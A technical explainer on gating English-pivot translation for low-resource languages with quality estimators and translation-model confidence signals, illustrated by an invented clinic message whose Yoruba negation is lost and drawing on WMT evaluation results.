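# Using translation quality estimation to decide when an English pivot should not be trusted

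## The pivot route and where a check can be placed

An English pivot is a way for an AI system to handle a language it processes poorly. A translation model turns the user's text into English, another model works on the English, and, if the user expects a reply, a translation model turns the answer back into the user's language. English is the usual pivot because language models, and the classifiers that sort messages by topic, urgency or harm, were mostly trained on English text. The method matters most for low-resource languages, which have little text for training models and even less that people have translated or rated. Some of these languages have many speakers, such as Kazakh, with about 19 million.

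Researchers call the classifier version translate-test. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as training a model on English examples, translating each incoming text into English when the system is in use, and carrying the prediction back. The result depends heavily on translation quality. In *To Translate or Not to Translate*, Ebing and Glavaš (2023) found that every translation-based method they tried performed far better than multilingual models trained on the task in English and applied directly to the low-resource language.

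The advantage of pivoting through English looks much smaller with newer models. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight large language models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Each model answered the Kazakh and Mongolian questions once directly and once by translating into English, answering, and translating back. English answers earned 90.7% of the available points. With the pivot, Kazakh scores rose from 76.9% to 77.2% and Mongolian scores from 74.0% to 74.6%. Two models with a lot of Chinese in their training data gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, while the five English-first models lost about a point. This is a small study by one author, a language model graded the answers, and each model did its own translation. Still, if the pivot adds only about a point on average, a few ruined translations can cancel the gain, so it becomes useful to know which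 inputs should not go through English.

### One message through the route

In an invented example, a clinic runs a message line for new parents, and the classifier that marks each message urgent or routine works only in English. A mother writes in Yoruba that her nine-day-old daughter has not been feeding since last night, and asks whether to bring her in. The inbound leg, the translation into English, drops the negation and produces "She has been feeding since last night." The classifier marks the message routine, and a language model drafts a reply in English saying the girl can wait for her next appointment. The outbound leg, the translation into Yoruba, is accurate and fluent, so the mother is told to stay at home.

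The lost negation is a mistranslation, because the English sentence addresses the same content as the Yoruba one but means something else. Translators often mistranslate idioms by rendering them word for word. An omission leaves out part of the source, such as the baby's age, though the rest of the translation may be accurate. A hallucination adds content with no basis in the source, such as a sentence saying that the girl has no fever. A translator can also leave text untranslated, copying one Yoruba word or the whole message into the output.

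Then there is output in the wrong language or dialect, mostly a hazard of the outbound leg. Aya Expanse, a model whose developers built it for broad language coverage, scored 82.3% in English in Beibitkhan's test and 15.7% in Kazakh, largely because it kept producing Kyrgyz, a close relative. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, also list wrong output language among the problems that came in with language models as translators. (WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams test their systems on common data.)

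Some of these failures are easy to catch. A language-identification program will flag most Yoruba left in an English output, and comparing lengths will flag a reply that lost half its sentences. Neither check will catch "She has been feeding since last night", which is good English of about the right length.

### The gate

A gate is a rule for deciding whether to trust a translation. It has a score, a threshold and a fallback. The score might come from an estimator, which is a separate model that predicts quality from the source and the translation without a human reference translation. It might also come from the translation model's own confidence, or from translating the text back and comparing the result with the source. The threshold is the score at which the gate stops accepting translations. The fallback handles the rejected cases, and can be a stronger translator, a classifier that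 works in the original language, a human, or a refusal to answer.

Each message then ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the translation was fit for the task and what the gate did with it.

| | Gate accepts | Gate diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Translation fit for the task | Correct accept: the classifier marks the message urgent within seconds | False reject: a Yoruba-speaking nurse reads a message that the classifier would have handled correctly |
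| Translation unfit for the task | False accept: the message goes through as routine | Correct reject: the nurse reads the original and calls the mother |

Whether a translation is fit for the task is a separate question from whether it is good English. "Baby not eat from last night" is poor English, but the classifier would very likely mark it urgent, so diverting it would be a false reject. The sentence about the baby feeding normally is excellent English, but letting it through would be a false accept. A correct reject helps only if the fallback does better than the translation would have, which is not a safe assumption for a low-resource language.

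### Two legs, two different problems

A gate can be placed either between the inbound leg and the English model or between the outbound leg and the user. Neither can replace the other. In the clinic example, an outbound gate would compare the English reply with its Yoruba translation and pass it because the two match. Only an inbound gate could have stopped the error. A system that only classifies messages has no outbound leg, so it can only have an inbound gate.

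The estimator also has different weaknesses on each leg. On the inbound leg, it can judge the quality of the English itself but is weakest in the source language, such as Yoruba, so the danger is that it misses a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. On the outbound leg, it handles the English source well but the output poorly, so it may miss broken grammar, an insulting register, or Kyrgyz in place of Kazakh.

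Some evidence suggests that estimators rely too heavily on the output. The WMT25 evaluation included Sentinel-cand, a scorer deliberately given only the translation and not the source. Its average agreement with human raters on individual segments (sentences or short paragraphs, each scored separately) was 0.494. COMETKiwi, an established estimator that receives both texts, got 0.484, so access to the source gave it no advantage over Sentinel-cand on this measure. On an inbound leg, a scorer that relies too heavily on the output would give the clinic message a high score.

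That comparison, like most of the newest evidence, comes from translation out of English or between other languages. WMT (2025) tested 16 translation directions, 13 of them out of English and none into it. WMT (2026) tested 21 directions, adding Northern Sámi, Ladin, Ligurian and Kazakh, but again none were into English. Yoruba to English and English to Yoruba are separate directions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. The field's main yearly test is therefore relevant to the leg out of English, while the decision in the clinic example depended on the leg into English.

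### How people rate translations

Developers train and test estimators against human ratings, most of which come from three rating schemes.

In Direct Assessment, a rater scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. Any bilingual speaker can do this quickly, but scores vary a lot between raters, who reward fluency more than faithfulness to the source. That is the wrong bias for an inbound gate, and COMETKiwi was trained on scores of this kind.

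Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, asks trained experts to mark every error, name its type and grade its severity. A formula turns the marks into a score, with weights from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021):

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

Under the 2025 rules, an untranslated segment scores a flat −25 and a minor punctuation slip only −0.1. The formula can rank a message with six clumsy but harmless phrases (−6) below one in which a single lost word reverses the meaning (−5). Repeating a text, errors included, doubles the penalty. MQM is also expensive, at up to about ten times the cost per segment, and many low-resource languages have no trained experts to hire.

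Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a compromise that WMT now uses for most directions. The rater highlights each error as minor or major, marks omissions on a "missing" tag, and then sets a slider from 0 to 100. On the slider, 0 means no meaning preserved, 33 some, 66 most, and 100 perfect meaning and grammar. In their English–German trial, a translation of a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard scored 17 because it replaced chard with lard. Another that lost only the speaker's label scored 86. The final score correlated at −0.52 with the number of major errors in a segment and at −0.20 with the number of minor errors, so raters attended mainly to major errors.

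The slider still describes the segment as a whole. A rater could reasonably give the clinic message 60, since most of its meaning survives. Longer segments make this worse, and WMT has used multi-sentence passages instead of single sentences since 2025. The scheme also drops MQM's error types. *In the Blind* (2026), an analysis of the WMT26 ratings, counted 561,481 marked errors across 48 translation systems. About half of the errors were major, and none had a category. Those ratings can show that an estimator misses major errors, but they would need relabelling to show whether it misses negations in particular.

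### Ranking translators and judging one translation

Published results for estimators report two kinds of agreement with human judgments. System-level agreement measures whether the estimator ranks whole translation systems as humans do, after averaging each system's scores over a test set. Segment-level agreement measures whether it scores individual translations as humans do. System-level results look better but are less useful for a gate, which has to judge individual translations.

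Averaging hides an estimator's errors on individual segments. Suppose those errors are random, typically 20 points up or down. Over 500 segments they mostly cancel, and the average lands within about a point of the truth. That would be accurate enough for a company choosing between two translators, but a gate judges one message at a time, so the score it uses would typically be off by the full 20 points.

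In the WMT25 results, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt came first at system level with 0.849 but eighteenth at segment level with 0.489. The best segment-level figure was 0.558, from a metric that compares the output with a human reference translation, which a gate does not have when it runs. Lavie and colleagues point out that the texts were unusually long and hard, so other material may give better numbers. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reported a similar gap for BLEU, a word-overlap metric, on translation into English in 2018, with correlations above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for segments.

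Human ratings also agree more closely on the ranking of systems than on single segments. In the trial by Kocmi and colleagues, Error Span Annotation put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an independent set of expert MQM ratings. On single segments, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.23 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the same people rated the same translations again two months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.40. Some of an estimator's apparent failure on segments must therefore come from noise in the ratings. Raters were more consistent about whether a segment contained a major error, with recall of 84.8% between two groups. However, one group marked more than twice as many errors as the other, which can inflate recall. The result is still encouraging for gates, which depend more on a yes-or-no judgment than on small differences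 in score.

Segment-level agreement is closer to what a gate needs, but not quite the same. WMT's main segment-level measure compares different translations of the same source text, while a gate usually has one translation and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold that also applies to other messages and perhaps to other languages. An estimator could rank every set of competing translations perfectly and still give 80 to bad translations from Hausa and 70 to good ones from Yoruba, so a gate set at 75 would accept the bad translations and reject the good ones.

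A new task from WMT (2026) comes closer. It asked participants to label each translation as error-free or not, without a reference. A translation counts as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 and marked no errors. The organisers score entries with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for labelling every translation the same way, a tempting strategy when one label is much more common. They also warn against applying the threshold of 85 to scores from other rating schemes without checking it. The standard is too strict for a gate in one respect, because an error of style or register makes a translation fail even when it would not have changed the English model's decision.

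## Reference-free quality estimation: how a score is produced

Some estimators predict a quality score directly, after training on translations that people have rated. Others list the errors they detect and calculate the score from them. A general-purpose language model can do either when prompted, with no training on ratings. The method matters for a gate because it determines which mistakes change the score and by how much.

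### Encoders trained on human ratings

COMETKiwi (2022) is the usual baseline. It joins the source and the translation into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes it through InfoXLM, an encoder pretrained on text in many languages. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding tokens. Because both texts are in the same sequence, the vector for the English word "feeding" can reflect the Yoruba verb and the negation next to it. A pooling step combines all the vectors into one, for example by averaging them, and a small network called the regression head converts that vector into a score.

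Whether the negation actually affects the score depends on training, which adjusts the encoder and the head until the predicted scores come close to human ones. The usual objective is to minimise the mean squared error over N rated translations:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (predicted score − human score)²

Lavie and colleagues report that COMETKiwi's human scores came from the WMT Direct Assessments of 2017 to 2019 and from MLQE-PE, another collection of rated translations.

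This objective does little to teach a model about rare errors. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 training translations lost a negation. Human raters gave those five 20 points each, the model gives them 80, and the model is off by 20 points on each of the other 995. The loss is (5 × 3,600 + 995 × 400) / 1,000 = 416. Scoring all five exactly right would lower it by 18, while being off by 19 points instead of 20 on the rest would lower it by about 39. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by scoring ordinary sentences a little better, even if it still misses lost negations.

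### Scoring with a large language model: MetricX-25

Newer estimators of this kind start from a large language model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google Translate converted Gemma 3, an open-weights model with 12 billion parameters, from a text generator into an encoder. The resulting estimator, MetricX-25, averages the token vectors and has a regression head on top, much like the smaller models. Its input also names the two languages and, where dialects differ, the region, so that the model can detect when copying part of the source is appropriate. Another label specifies whether the score should follow MQM or Error Span Annotation.

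The team trained it in two stages. The first used standardised Direct Assessment scores from 2015 to 2023, and the model received only the translation and a human reference. The second mixed equal amounts of Direct Assessment and MQM data and always included the source, sometimes with a reference and sometimes without. The finished model can therefore work in a gate, where no reference exists, by leaving that part of the input out. On WMT24 data, removing the reference lowered segment-level accuracy only slightly, from 55.5% to 54.8% for English to German and from 57.7% to 56.7% for Japanese to Chinese.

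The kind of rating matters more, at least in some translation directions. With references available, a version trained only on Direct Assessment reached 50.4% for English to German, while the two-stage recipe reached 55.7%. For English to Spanish, the gain was under one point.

Juraska and colleagues also added a small share of synthetic bad translations, because ordinary WMT data contain too few of them. These included translations with missing or added content, fluent text unrelated to the source, and missing punctuation. This is a sensible way to address rare errors, but it depends on the developers anticipating them.

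### Marking errors and adding them up

An error-span model marks the faulty parts of a translation. xCOMET is an encoder, with 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters, that labels errors by severity and predicts an overall score. GemSpanEval, from the same team as MetricX-25, is a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that writes out a list of errors. Each entry gives the faulty text and the error's severity and category. For an omission, the model copies the missing words from the source. If the faulty text occurs more than once, the entry includes neighbouring words so that software can find the right place. In the WMT24 English–German ratings, 21% of marked errors needed these extra words.

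The MQM weights then turn a list into a score. Suppose the clinic's translator renders the mother's message as "My daughter of nine days has been feeding since last night. Do I bring her to there?" An expert would mark "has been feeding" as a major error, and "of nine days" and "to there" as minor ones:

score = −5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −7

A gate that rejects scores below −4 would divert the message. But if the model marks the two awkward phrases and misses the lost negation, the score is −2 and the message goes through. This failure is plausible because "of nine days" looks wrong in the English alone, and "has been feeding" does not.

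Detectors miss many errors. In the WMT25 test of error marking, GemSpanEval had the best average F1, a measure that combines precision (how much of the marked text was wrong) with recall (how much of the wrong text the model marked). Its F1 was only 13.5%, with precision of 27.7% and recall of 10.9%. A second human rater scored 47.5% on the translation directions where one was available. GemSpanEval also had a human reference in most of these directions, which a gate would not have. Removing the reference can lower the score substantially. In tests by Juraska and colleagues on Japanese to Chinese, the larger xCOMET fell from 24.9% to 14.3% without it.

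These figures are probably too harsh for judging gates. WMT25 counted characters, so a model lost credit for marking the right error with the wrong boundaries, and long errors counted for more than short ones, such as a dropped "not". Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object to that weighting because human raters assign severity regardless of length. They prefer a measure that gives every marked error equal weight across the whole test set. On the WMT25 translations with MQM ratings, a prompted Qwen3 model ranked first out of 13 by that measure, but tenth when they scored each translation separately and averaged the results.

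The reversal may occur because between 18.9% and 77% of the translations in the MQM test sets examined contain no marked errors, and a detector that reports very few errors gets a perfect score on all of those. A gate built on such a detector would look accurate while letting most bad translations through.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

The simplest way to get a score is to prompt a language model for one. GEMBA, introduced in 2023, prompted GPT models for a score like those in Direct Assessment. A later version, GEMBA-MQM, prompted GPT-4 to mark errors and their severity, using the same three worked examples for every language. GEMBA V2 uses a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, and combines ten scores for each segment because scores can vary between runs.

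TASER uses o3, an OpenAI model that produces a chain of reasoning before it answers. In *TASER* (2025), Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues report that a structured template with detailed instructions worked better than an open-ended question, and that more reasoning effort did not help. On WMT24 data, TASER's best segment-level accuracy without a reference was 58.4%, against 54.7% for COMETKiwi. Sentinel-cand, which ignores the source, reached 56.0%, so access to the source, a much larger model and a chain of reasoning together added only 2.4 points. The comparison covers three translation directions, and Maheswaran and colleagues acknowledge that o3's training data may have included the test data.

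One response is to separate the checks that need the source text from those that don't. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. In the accuracy pass, the model receives the source and the translation and looks for changed, missing or invented meaning. In the fluency pass, it receives only the translation. In the consistency pass, it checks a whole document for names or terms that change. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the total severity, so errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give −6. One error of severity 4 therefore lowers the score only as much as four errors of severity 1.

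The accuracy pass is the useful part for an inbound gate. An English classifier can usually tolerate poor grammar, so a gate could ignore the fluency pass and avoid many false rejects. Kim and colleagues did not submit a variant that ignored the fluency pass, but they did submit one without the consistency pass. They found that the consistency pass changed 10.1% of scores but only 0.7% of the labels that separated error-free translations from faulty ones.

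By contrast, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, made the task as simple as possible. They prompt GPT-5.4 for one score per segment, with reasoning turned off and no request to list errors or justify the score. They looked for prompts that separated error-free translations from faulty ones better than COMETKiwi and xCOMET did. They also favoured prompts whose results changed little when the threshold moved, which is useful for a gate whose ideal threshold is unknown. Neither team had official human ratings for the WMT26 data when it wrote its paper, so it is unclear which design works better.

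### Why estimators depend on rated languages

| Estimator | Base model | Human ratings used in training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | InfoXLM | Direct Assessment, 2017–2019, and MLQE-PE | One score |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Direct Assessment, 2015–2023, and MQM, 2020–2023 | One score |
| xCOMET | Encoder, 3.5 or 10.7 billion parameters | Human quality scores and MQM error marks | Marked errors and a score |
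| GemSpanEval | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | MQM error marks, 2020–2024 | Marked errors |
| GEMBA-MQM | GPT-4 | None; three examples in the prompt | Marked errors |
| TASER | o3 | None | One score |

Gemma 3 supports more than 140 languages, but the ratings cover far fewer. Juraska and colleagues count nearly 50 translation directions with Direct Assessment scores at WMT and only seven with MQM ratings. Four are from English into German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, one is from Japanese into Chinese, and only two are into English, from Hebrew and Chinese. They also left out the 2021 Direct Assessment scores for translations into English because of their poor quality.

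A trained estimator will still return a score for Yoruba to English, but its training data included Yoruba only as general text, without rated translations. The score therefore depends on error patterns learned from the directions that did have ratings. This is one reason estimators are weakest on the source side of an inbound leg.

Prompted models avoid the training problem, but their developers still need ratings to choose a prompt and a threshold. Garland and Berger developed theirs on English to Chinese and English to German. They had no ratings for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they built a substitute from 2,000 segments. They treated half as error-free and damaged the other half with random punctuation errors, dropped or added words, and pieces of untranslated source. They describe the result as "somewhat artificial". Random damage is usually visible, whereas a modern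 translation system is more likely to produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

### Fluent output that departs from the source

Average agreement with human ratings is a poor measure of how well an estimator handles any one kind of error, so researchers also build challenge sets, collections of examples designed to make estimators fail. WMT invites outside teams to contribute them each year and cites ACES, a set of translation accuracy errors, as an example to follow. Many challenge sets use minimal pairs, which are two translations that differ in a single respect, and test whether the estimator scores the better one higher.

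CoDrift, a WMT25 challenge set with 3,326 items in three translation directions, tests whether estimators detect fluent but unfaithful output. Language models wrote the translations, which begin faithfully and then drift into content with no basis in the source. The drift varies in length and in how close it stays to the original topic. Lavie and colleagues report that COMETKiwi, MetricX and another estimator, ReMedy, often gave these translations high scores. The result is especially worrying for MetricX because its developers had added fluent but unrelated translations to its training data. A wholly unrelated translation is evidently easier to recognise than one that starts well and departs from the source partway through.

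### Changed names, words and negations

Single-word errors are harder still to detect. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests whether metrics catch them in translation into English, so it is unusually relevant to the inbound leg. Three experts studied several language models' translations of 150 difficult passages and identified eight types of error that would mislead a scholar. The team then altered GPT-4o-mini translations so that each contained exactly one such error. For example, "duke" became "king", "he" became "I", "crow" became "pigeon", or the subject of a sentence disappeared. After manual checking, 1,031 pairs of original and altered translations remained, along with 334 pairs in which the change was harmless, such as a different way of writing a name.

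The estimators included GEMBA and reference-free versions of xCOMET and MetricX-24. All of them passed an easy preliminary test, scoring the original translation above an unrelated one and above the same words in random order. Each missed some of the single errors, though MetricX-24 did best overall. An estimator can therefore reliably detect gross failures and still miss a one-word change that alters who did what.

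Applying this to a medical message line calls for caution. Classical Chinese leaves out subjects and tenses that English requires, so even specialists can disagree about a translation, and the two annotators who checked the pairs agreed on 67% of their judgments. None of the eight error types is a lost negation or a changed number. Swapping "duke" for "king" is a fair stand-in for changing a name, but the clinic would need its own test for negations, ages and doses. This would be fairly easy to build. A Yoruba speaker could take 200 correct translations of real messages, reverse one negation or change one number in each, and compare the scores of the correct and altered versions.

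A gate uses a fixed threshold, so it would not be enough for the correct translation in each pair to score slightly higher than the altered one. The clinic should count the pairs in which the correct translation scores above its threshold and the altered one scores below it.

### Catastrophic failures

Lavie and colleagues ran a test closer to what a gate does. They called a translation catastrophic if a human rater scored it below 10 out of 100, and measured how well each estimator detected these translations. They chose each estimator's threshold after the fact to give the best F1, so a real gate would probably do worse.

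For English to Serbian, where some systems wrote in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, COMETKiwi reached 55%, a prompted Claude 4 reached 73%, and a second human rater reached 86%. TASER without a reference reached only 23%. For English to Egyptian Arabic, COMETKiwi's 84% is less impressive than it looks, because a scorer that received only the source and not the translation reached 76%. For English to Russian, COMETKiwi and the human rater both scored 13%.

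Some estimators also gave unexpected scores to empty sources and empty translations in MSLC25, another WMT25 challenge set, although such cases ought to be trivial. It therefore makes sense for a gate to do quick checks for length, script and language before running an estimator.

### Correct translations with low scores

An estimator can also penalise a usable translation. GAMBIT+, a challenge set for gender bias, takes texts in English, Turkish and Finnish that mention an occupation without giving the person's gender. It pairs each text with a masculine and a feminine translation in a language that requires one or the other. Both are acceptable, so their scores should be nearly identical. Every estimator in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference between the two scores. The average normalised gap was over 100% for one estimator and under 4% for others. Most estimators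 scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. On an outbound leg, that bias could send a correct reply to the fallback because of the gender of a noun.

Kim and colleagues found that machine translations corrected by people ranked highest in FACET's ranking of WMT26 translations, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind many machine systems. The corrected versions may simply have been more polished, or the judge may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source over freer ones. Kim and colleagues could not tell which without human ratings. If the judge does favour closeness to the source, a gate would tend to reject natural renderings of idioms and accept word-for-word versions that often get them wrong.

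Clumsy but usable translations such as "Baby not eat from last night" can get low scores because raters take points off for bad English, and an estimator that predicts their scores accurately will do the same.

### How a score hides the error that matters

Many methods average over the text, so one serious error affects the score less in a longer message. SEGALE-QE, an entry at WMT25, splits a long translation into sentences, matches them to the source and scores each one from 0 to 25, where 25 is worst. A sentence with no counterpart in the other text gets 25, and the final score is the mean. If a translation of a ten-sentence message drops the sentence saying that a baby is not feeding and renders the other nine perfectly, it scores 2.5, half the MQM penalty for a single major error.

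Training data can produce the same effect. ROBERTA-LS, another WMT25 entry, was trained on longer segments made by joining short rated ones. Each longer segment's score was the average of the short segments' scores, weighted by length. Suppose a 60-word message contains a four-word sentence, "She is not feeding", which the translator gets completely wrong. If that sentence deserves 0 and the rest deserves 95, the average is (4 × 0 + 56 × 95) / 60, or about 89. An estimator that has learned this averaging perfectly will give the message 89, which is above the 85 points that WMT26 requires of an error-free translation.

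Adding up penalties, as MQM and FACET do, avoids this dilution, but minor errors can add up to make a long message look bad. A gate can instead ignore the total and reject any translation with a major error. This rule can use an error-span model, which marks errors and their severity. WMT now automatically converts error-span entries into scores and into labels that mark translations as error-free, and the results will show how well marked errors support each use. If an estimator only returns scores, a gate can score each sentence separately and act on the lowest.

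Judging a message by its worst-scoring sentence makes false alarms more likely in longer messages, because each additional sentence could be wrongly flagged. If an estimator wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, and its mistakes are independent, the gate will divert about 40% of ten-sentence messages that contain no errors.

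## The translation model's own confidence

A trained estimator learns to recognise bad translations from human ratings, and Yoruba has very few. The translation model provides another signal that needs no ratings to compute. Before writing each token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Low probabilities for the chosen tokens, or probabilities spread across many alternatives, often accompany a poor translation. Researchers call such signals model confidence, but a probability of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the translation is right. A clinic would still need some labelled messages to choose a threshold.

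### Probability and entropy

The simplest signal is the average log-probability of the output. For a translation of T tokens:

log-probability = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | source, earlier tokens)

The highest possible score is 0, and lower scores mean less confidence. Without the division by T, long translations would score worse simply because they have more tokens.

Suppose the clinic's translator has written "She has" and gives "been" a probability of 0.6 and "not" only 0.3. It then produces "She has been feeding since last night", with a probability of 0.9 for each of the other six words. Treating each word as one token, the score is (6 × log 0.9 + log 0.6) / 7, or about −0.16. A better translator gets the negation right but splits its probability among three good verbs, "fed" at 0.3, "eaten" at 0.3 and "nursed" at 0.25. If its other six words also have a probability of 0.9, its output,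 "She has not fed since last night", scores about −0.26. Because the correct translation scores lower than the wrong one, no threshold on this score can accept the first and reject the second.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, averaged over the translation:

entropy = −(1/T) × Σ over tokens Σ over vocabulary p × log p

Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, and it rises as more candidates share it. It doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't depend on whether the candidates mean the same thing. If a single other word takes the leftover probability, the harmless choice of verb has an entropy of about 1.35, while the dangerous choice between "been" and "not" has an entropy of only about 0.90.

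*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) proposes a correction that raises the score where several options look viable. The corrected score's correlation with output quality was 0.208 higher on average than that of plain sequence probability, across tasks that included translation and summarisation. The correction should reduce false rejects, but it would not help with the clinic message and might even raise its score, since "been" and "not" both look viable.

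Overconfidence is the more dangerous error. Once a model has begun a familiar sentence, the next words are easy to predict with or without the source. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence inviting guests to go up to their rooms and enjoy the view, which the model translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Few outputs of this kind were exact copies of training sentences, but they contained long stretches that appeared often in the training data.

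Averaging token log-probabilities can also hide improbable words. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared two translations from Estonian that human raters scored at 62 and 1 out of 100. Their average log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the much worse translation scored slightly higher. It combined very probable function words, such as "the" and "of", with improbable content words. The standard deviation of the token log-probabilities captures this variation, and in some translation directions it correlated better with human scores than the average did.

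### Translating the same text several times

Another approach is to disturb the model slightly and measure how much changes. Dropout, a training technique, switches off random parts of the network. If it stays on during translation, every pass uses a slightly different network. The simplest use is to keep the original translation and calculate its log-probability N times:

mean = (1/N) × Σ score

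variance = (1/N) × Σ (score − mean)²

A low mean or a high variance suggests that the model's confidence depends on details of the network that should not matter. Fomicheva and colleagues used 30 passes, but passes beyond the first 10 added very little.

A costlier method generates N new translations and compares them with each other:

agreement = average similarity over all pairs of translations

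The similarity measure was Meteor, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts. The model translated an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, the candle became a penny in one version and a carpenter in another, and a third version had a chicken and a coffin. The dropout translations of a well-translated sentence differed only in small ways, such as "gap" for "split".

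Users of a large language model can get similar variety by sampling each token at random according to its probability. Either way, agreement measures stability, and translations that all get a Yoruba negation wrong in the same way will agree perfectly. Word overlap is also a crude measure of agreement when one short word can reverse the meaning. The clinic could instead run its English classifier on every sample and divert the message if any sample is classified as urgent. In the example above, where "not" had a probability of 0.3, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of ten samples would contain it.

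### Asking for a confidence score

A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which researchers call verbalised confidence. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) studies this for translation by prompting the model to rate how certain it is that each word of the output is correct, with scores of about 0.2 or less for doubtful words and 0.8 or more for certain ones. Word-level scores suit a gate because it can act on the lowest one.

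These prompts describe the translation as the work of "an LLM" and instruct the model to identify any part that might have issues, so the method is very similar to the prompted estimators described earlier. The main difference is that the judge may be the same model as the translator. A model that misread the Yoruba while translating will probably misread it again while judging. The prompts also instruct the model to mark words that could be "rendered more precisely or naturally", so a gate for an English classifier would benefit from a narrower instruction.

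### The 2020 study

Earlier collections of human ratings rarely came with the models that produced the translations, so nobody could compare the ratings with the models' probabilities. Fomicheva and colleagues fixed this by training their own models for six translation directions and collecting ratings for 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in each. At least three professional translators scored every translation from 0 to 100, and six scored those in the test set. The table gives each signal's correlation with the human scores, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows results for BERT-BiRNN, the better of the study's two trained estimators.

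| Direction | Average human score | Log-probability | Entropy (sign reversed) | Mean under dropout | Agreement under dropout | BERT-BiRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.473 |
| Nepali–English | 37.7 | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.546 |
| Estonian–English | 64.4 | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.763 |
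| English–German | 84.8 | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 0.273 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.371 |

Every signal did better on Sinhala and Nepali than on German and Chinese, mostly because translation quality varied more. Three quarters of the German translations scored above 80, which left little variation to predict, whereas the Sinhala ones ranged from useless to excellent. The higher correlations therefore don't show that the models for low-resource languages were better at detecting their own errors. The comparison is also confounded by translation direction, since the German and Chinese translations were from English and the Sinhala and Nepali ones were into English.

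Comparisons within a row are more useful. For Sinhala and Nepali, agreement under dropout did better than BERT-BiRNN, which was trained on 7,000 rated translations per direction. This was impressive for a method that needed no rated translations. However, BERT-BiRNN is long out of date, and even a correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in human scores unexplained.

A smaller experiment suggests that plain log-probability may be a poor way to detect unfamiliar text. Fomicheva and colleagues compared the Estonian model's confidence on text like its training data with its confidence on the 500 Wikipedia sentences least like it. The average log-probability barely changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, while the mean under dropout fell from −0.592 to −0.685, a statistically significant difference. Messages from worried parents are probably unlike most of a Yoruba translation model's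 training data, so the clinic should prefer a dropout or sampling signal if it can run one.

### Hallucinations

Confidence signals have worked better for detecting hallucinations than for estimating quality in general. Guerreiro and colleagues ran a German–English model on about 1.3 million sentences, used several detectors to flag suspicious translations, and had professional translators annotate 3,415 of them. Only 294 were hallucinations. Some repeated a phrase over and over, while others were fluent but strongly or completely detached from the source.

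The model's log-probability was the best detector that didn't need a reference translation, and it did about as well as COMET, which uses one. COMET-QE, an older reference-free estimator from the same family as COMETKiwi, was good at finding ordinary errors but missed almost all of the translations that were completely detached from the source. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the training data for such estimators contained too few terrible translations.

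The two signals therefore fail on different translations. When Guerreiro and colleagues counted a translation as suspicious only if both scores were bad, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had found. A gate should divert a message when either score is bad, even though this means more false rejects. In a sample of 200 translations that log-probability had flagged, a third were correct, so false rejects are already common.

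These results come from one well-resourced translation direction and a small model of an older design. The annotators saw only translations that at least one detector had flagged, so the figures leave out any hallucination that every detector missed.

### Omissions and low-resource languages

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to 18 translation directions, including English to and from Yoruba, Kashmiri and Manipuri. The translations came from NLLB-200, a publicly available model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. Professional translators marked the hallucinated and omitted words in 144 to 197 translations per direction. The scores below, averaged over all directions, are the share of pairs of translations that a signal ranked correctly by severity. Guessing would give 0.5.

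| Signal | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ALTI: how far the output depends on the source | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTI-T: how far the model used each source word | 0.58 | 0.77 |
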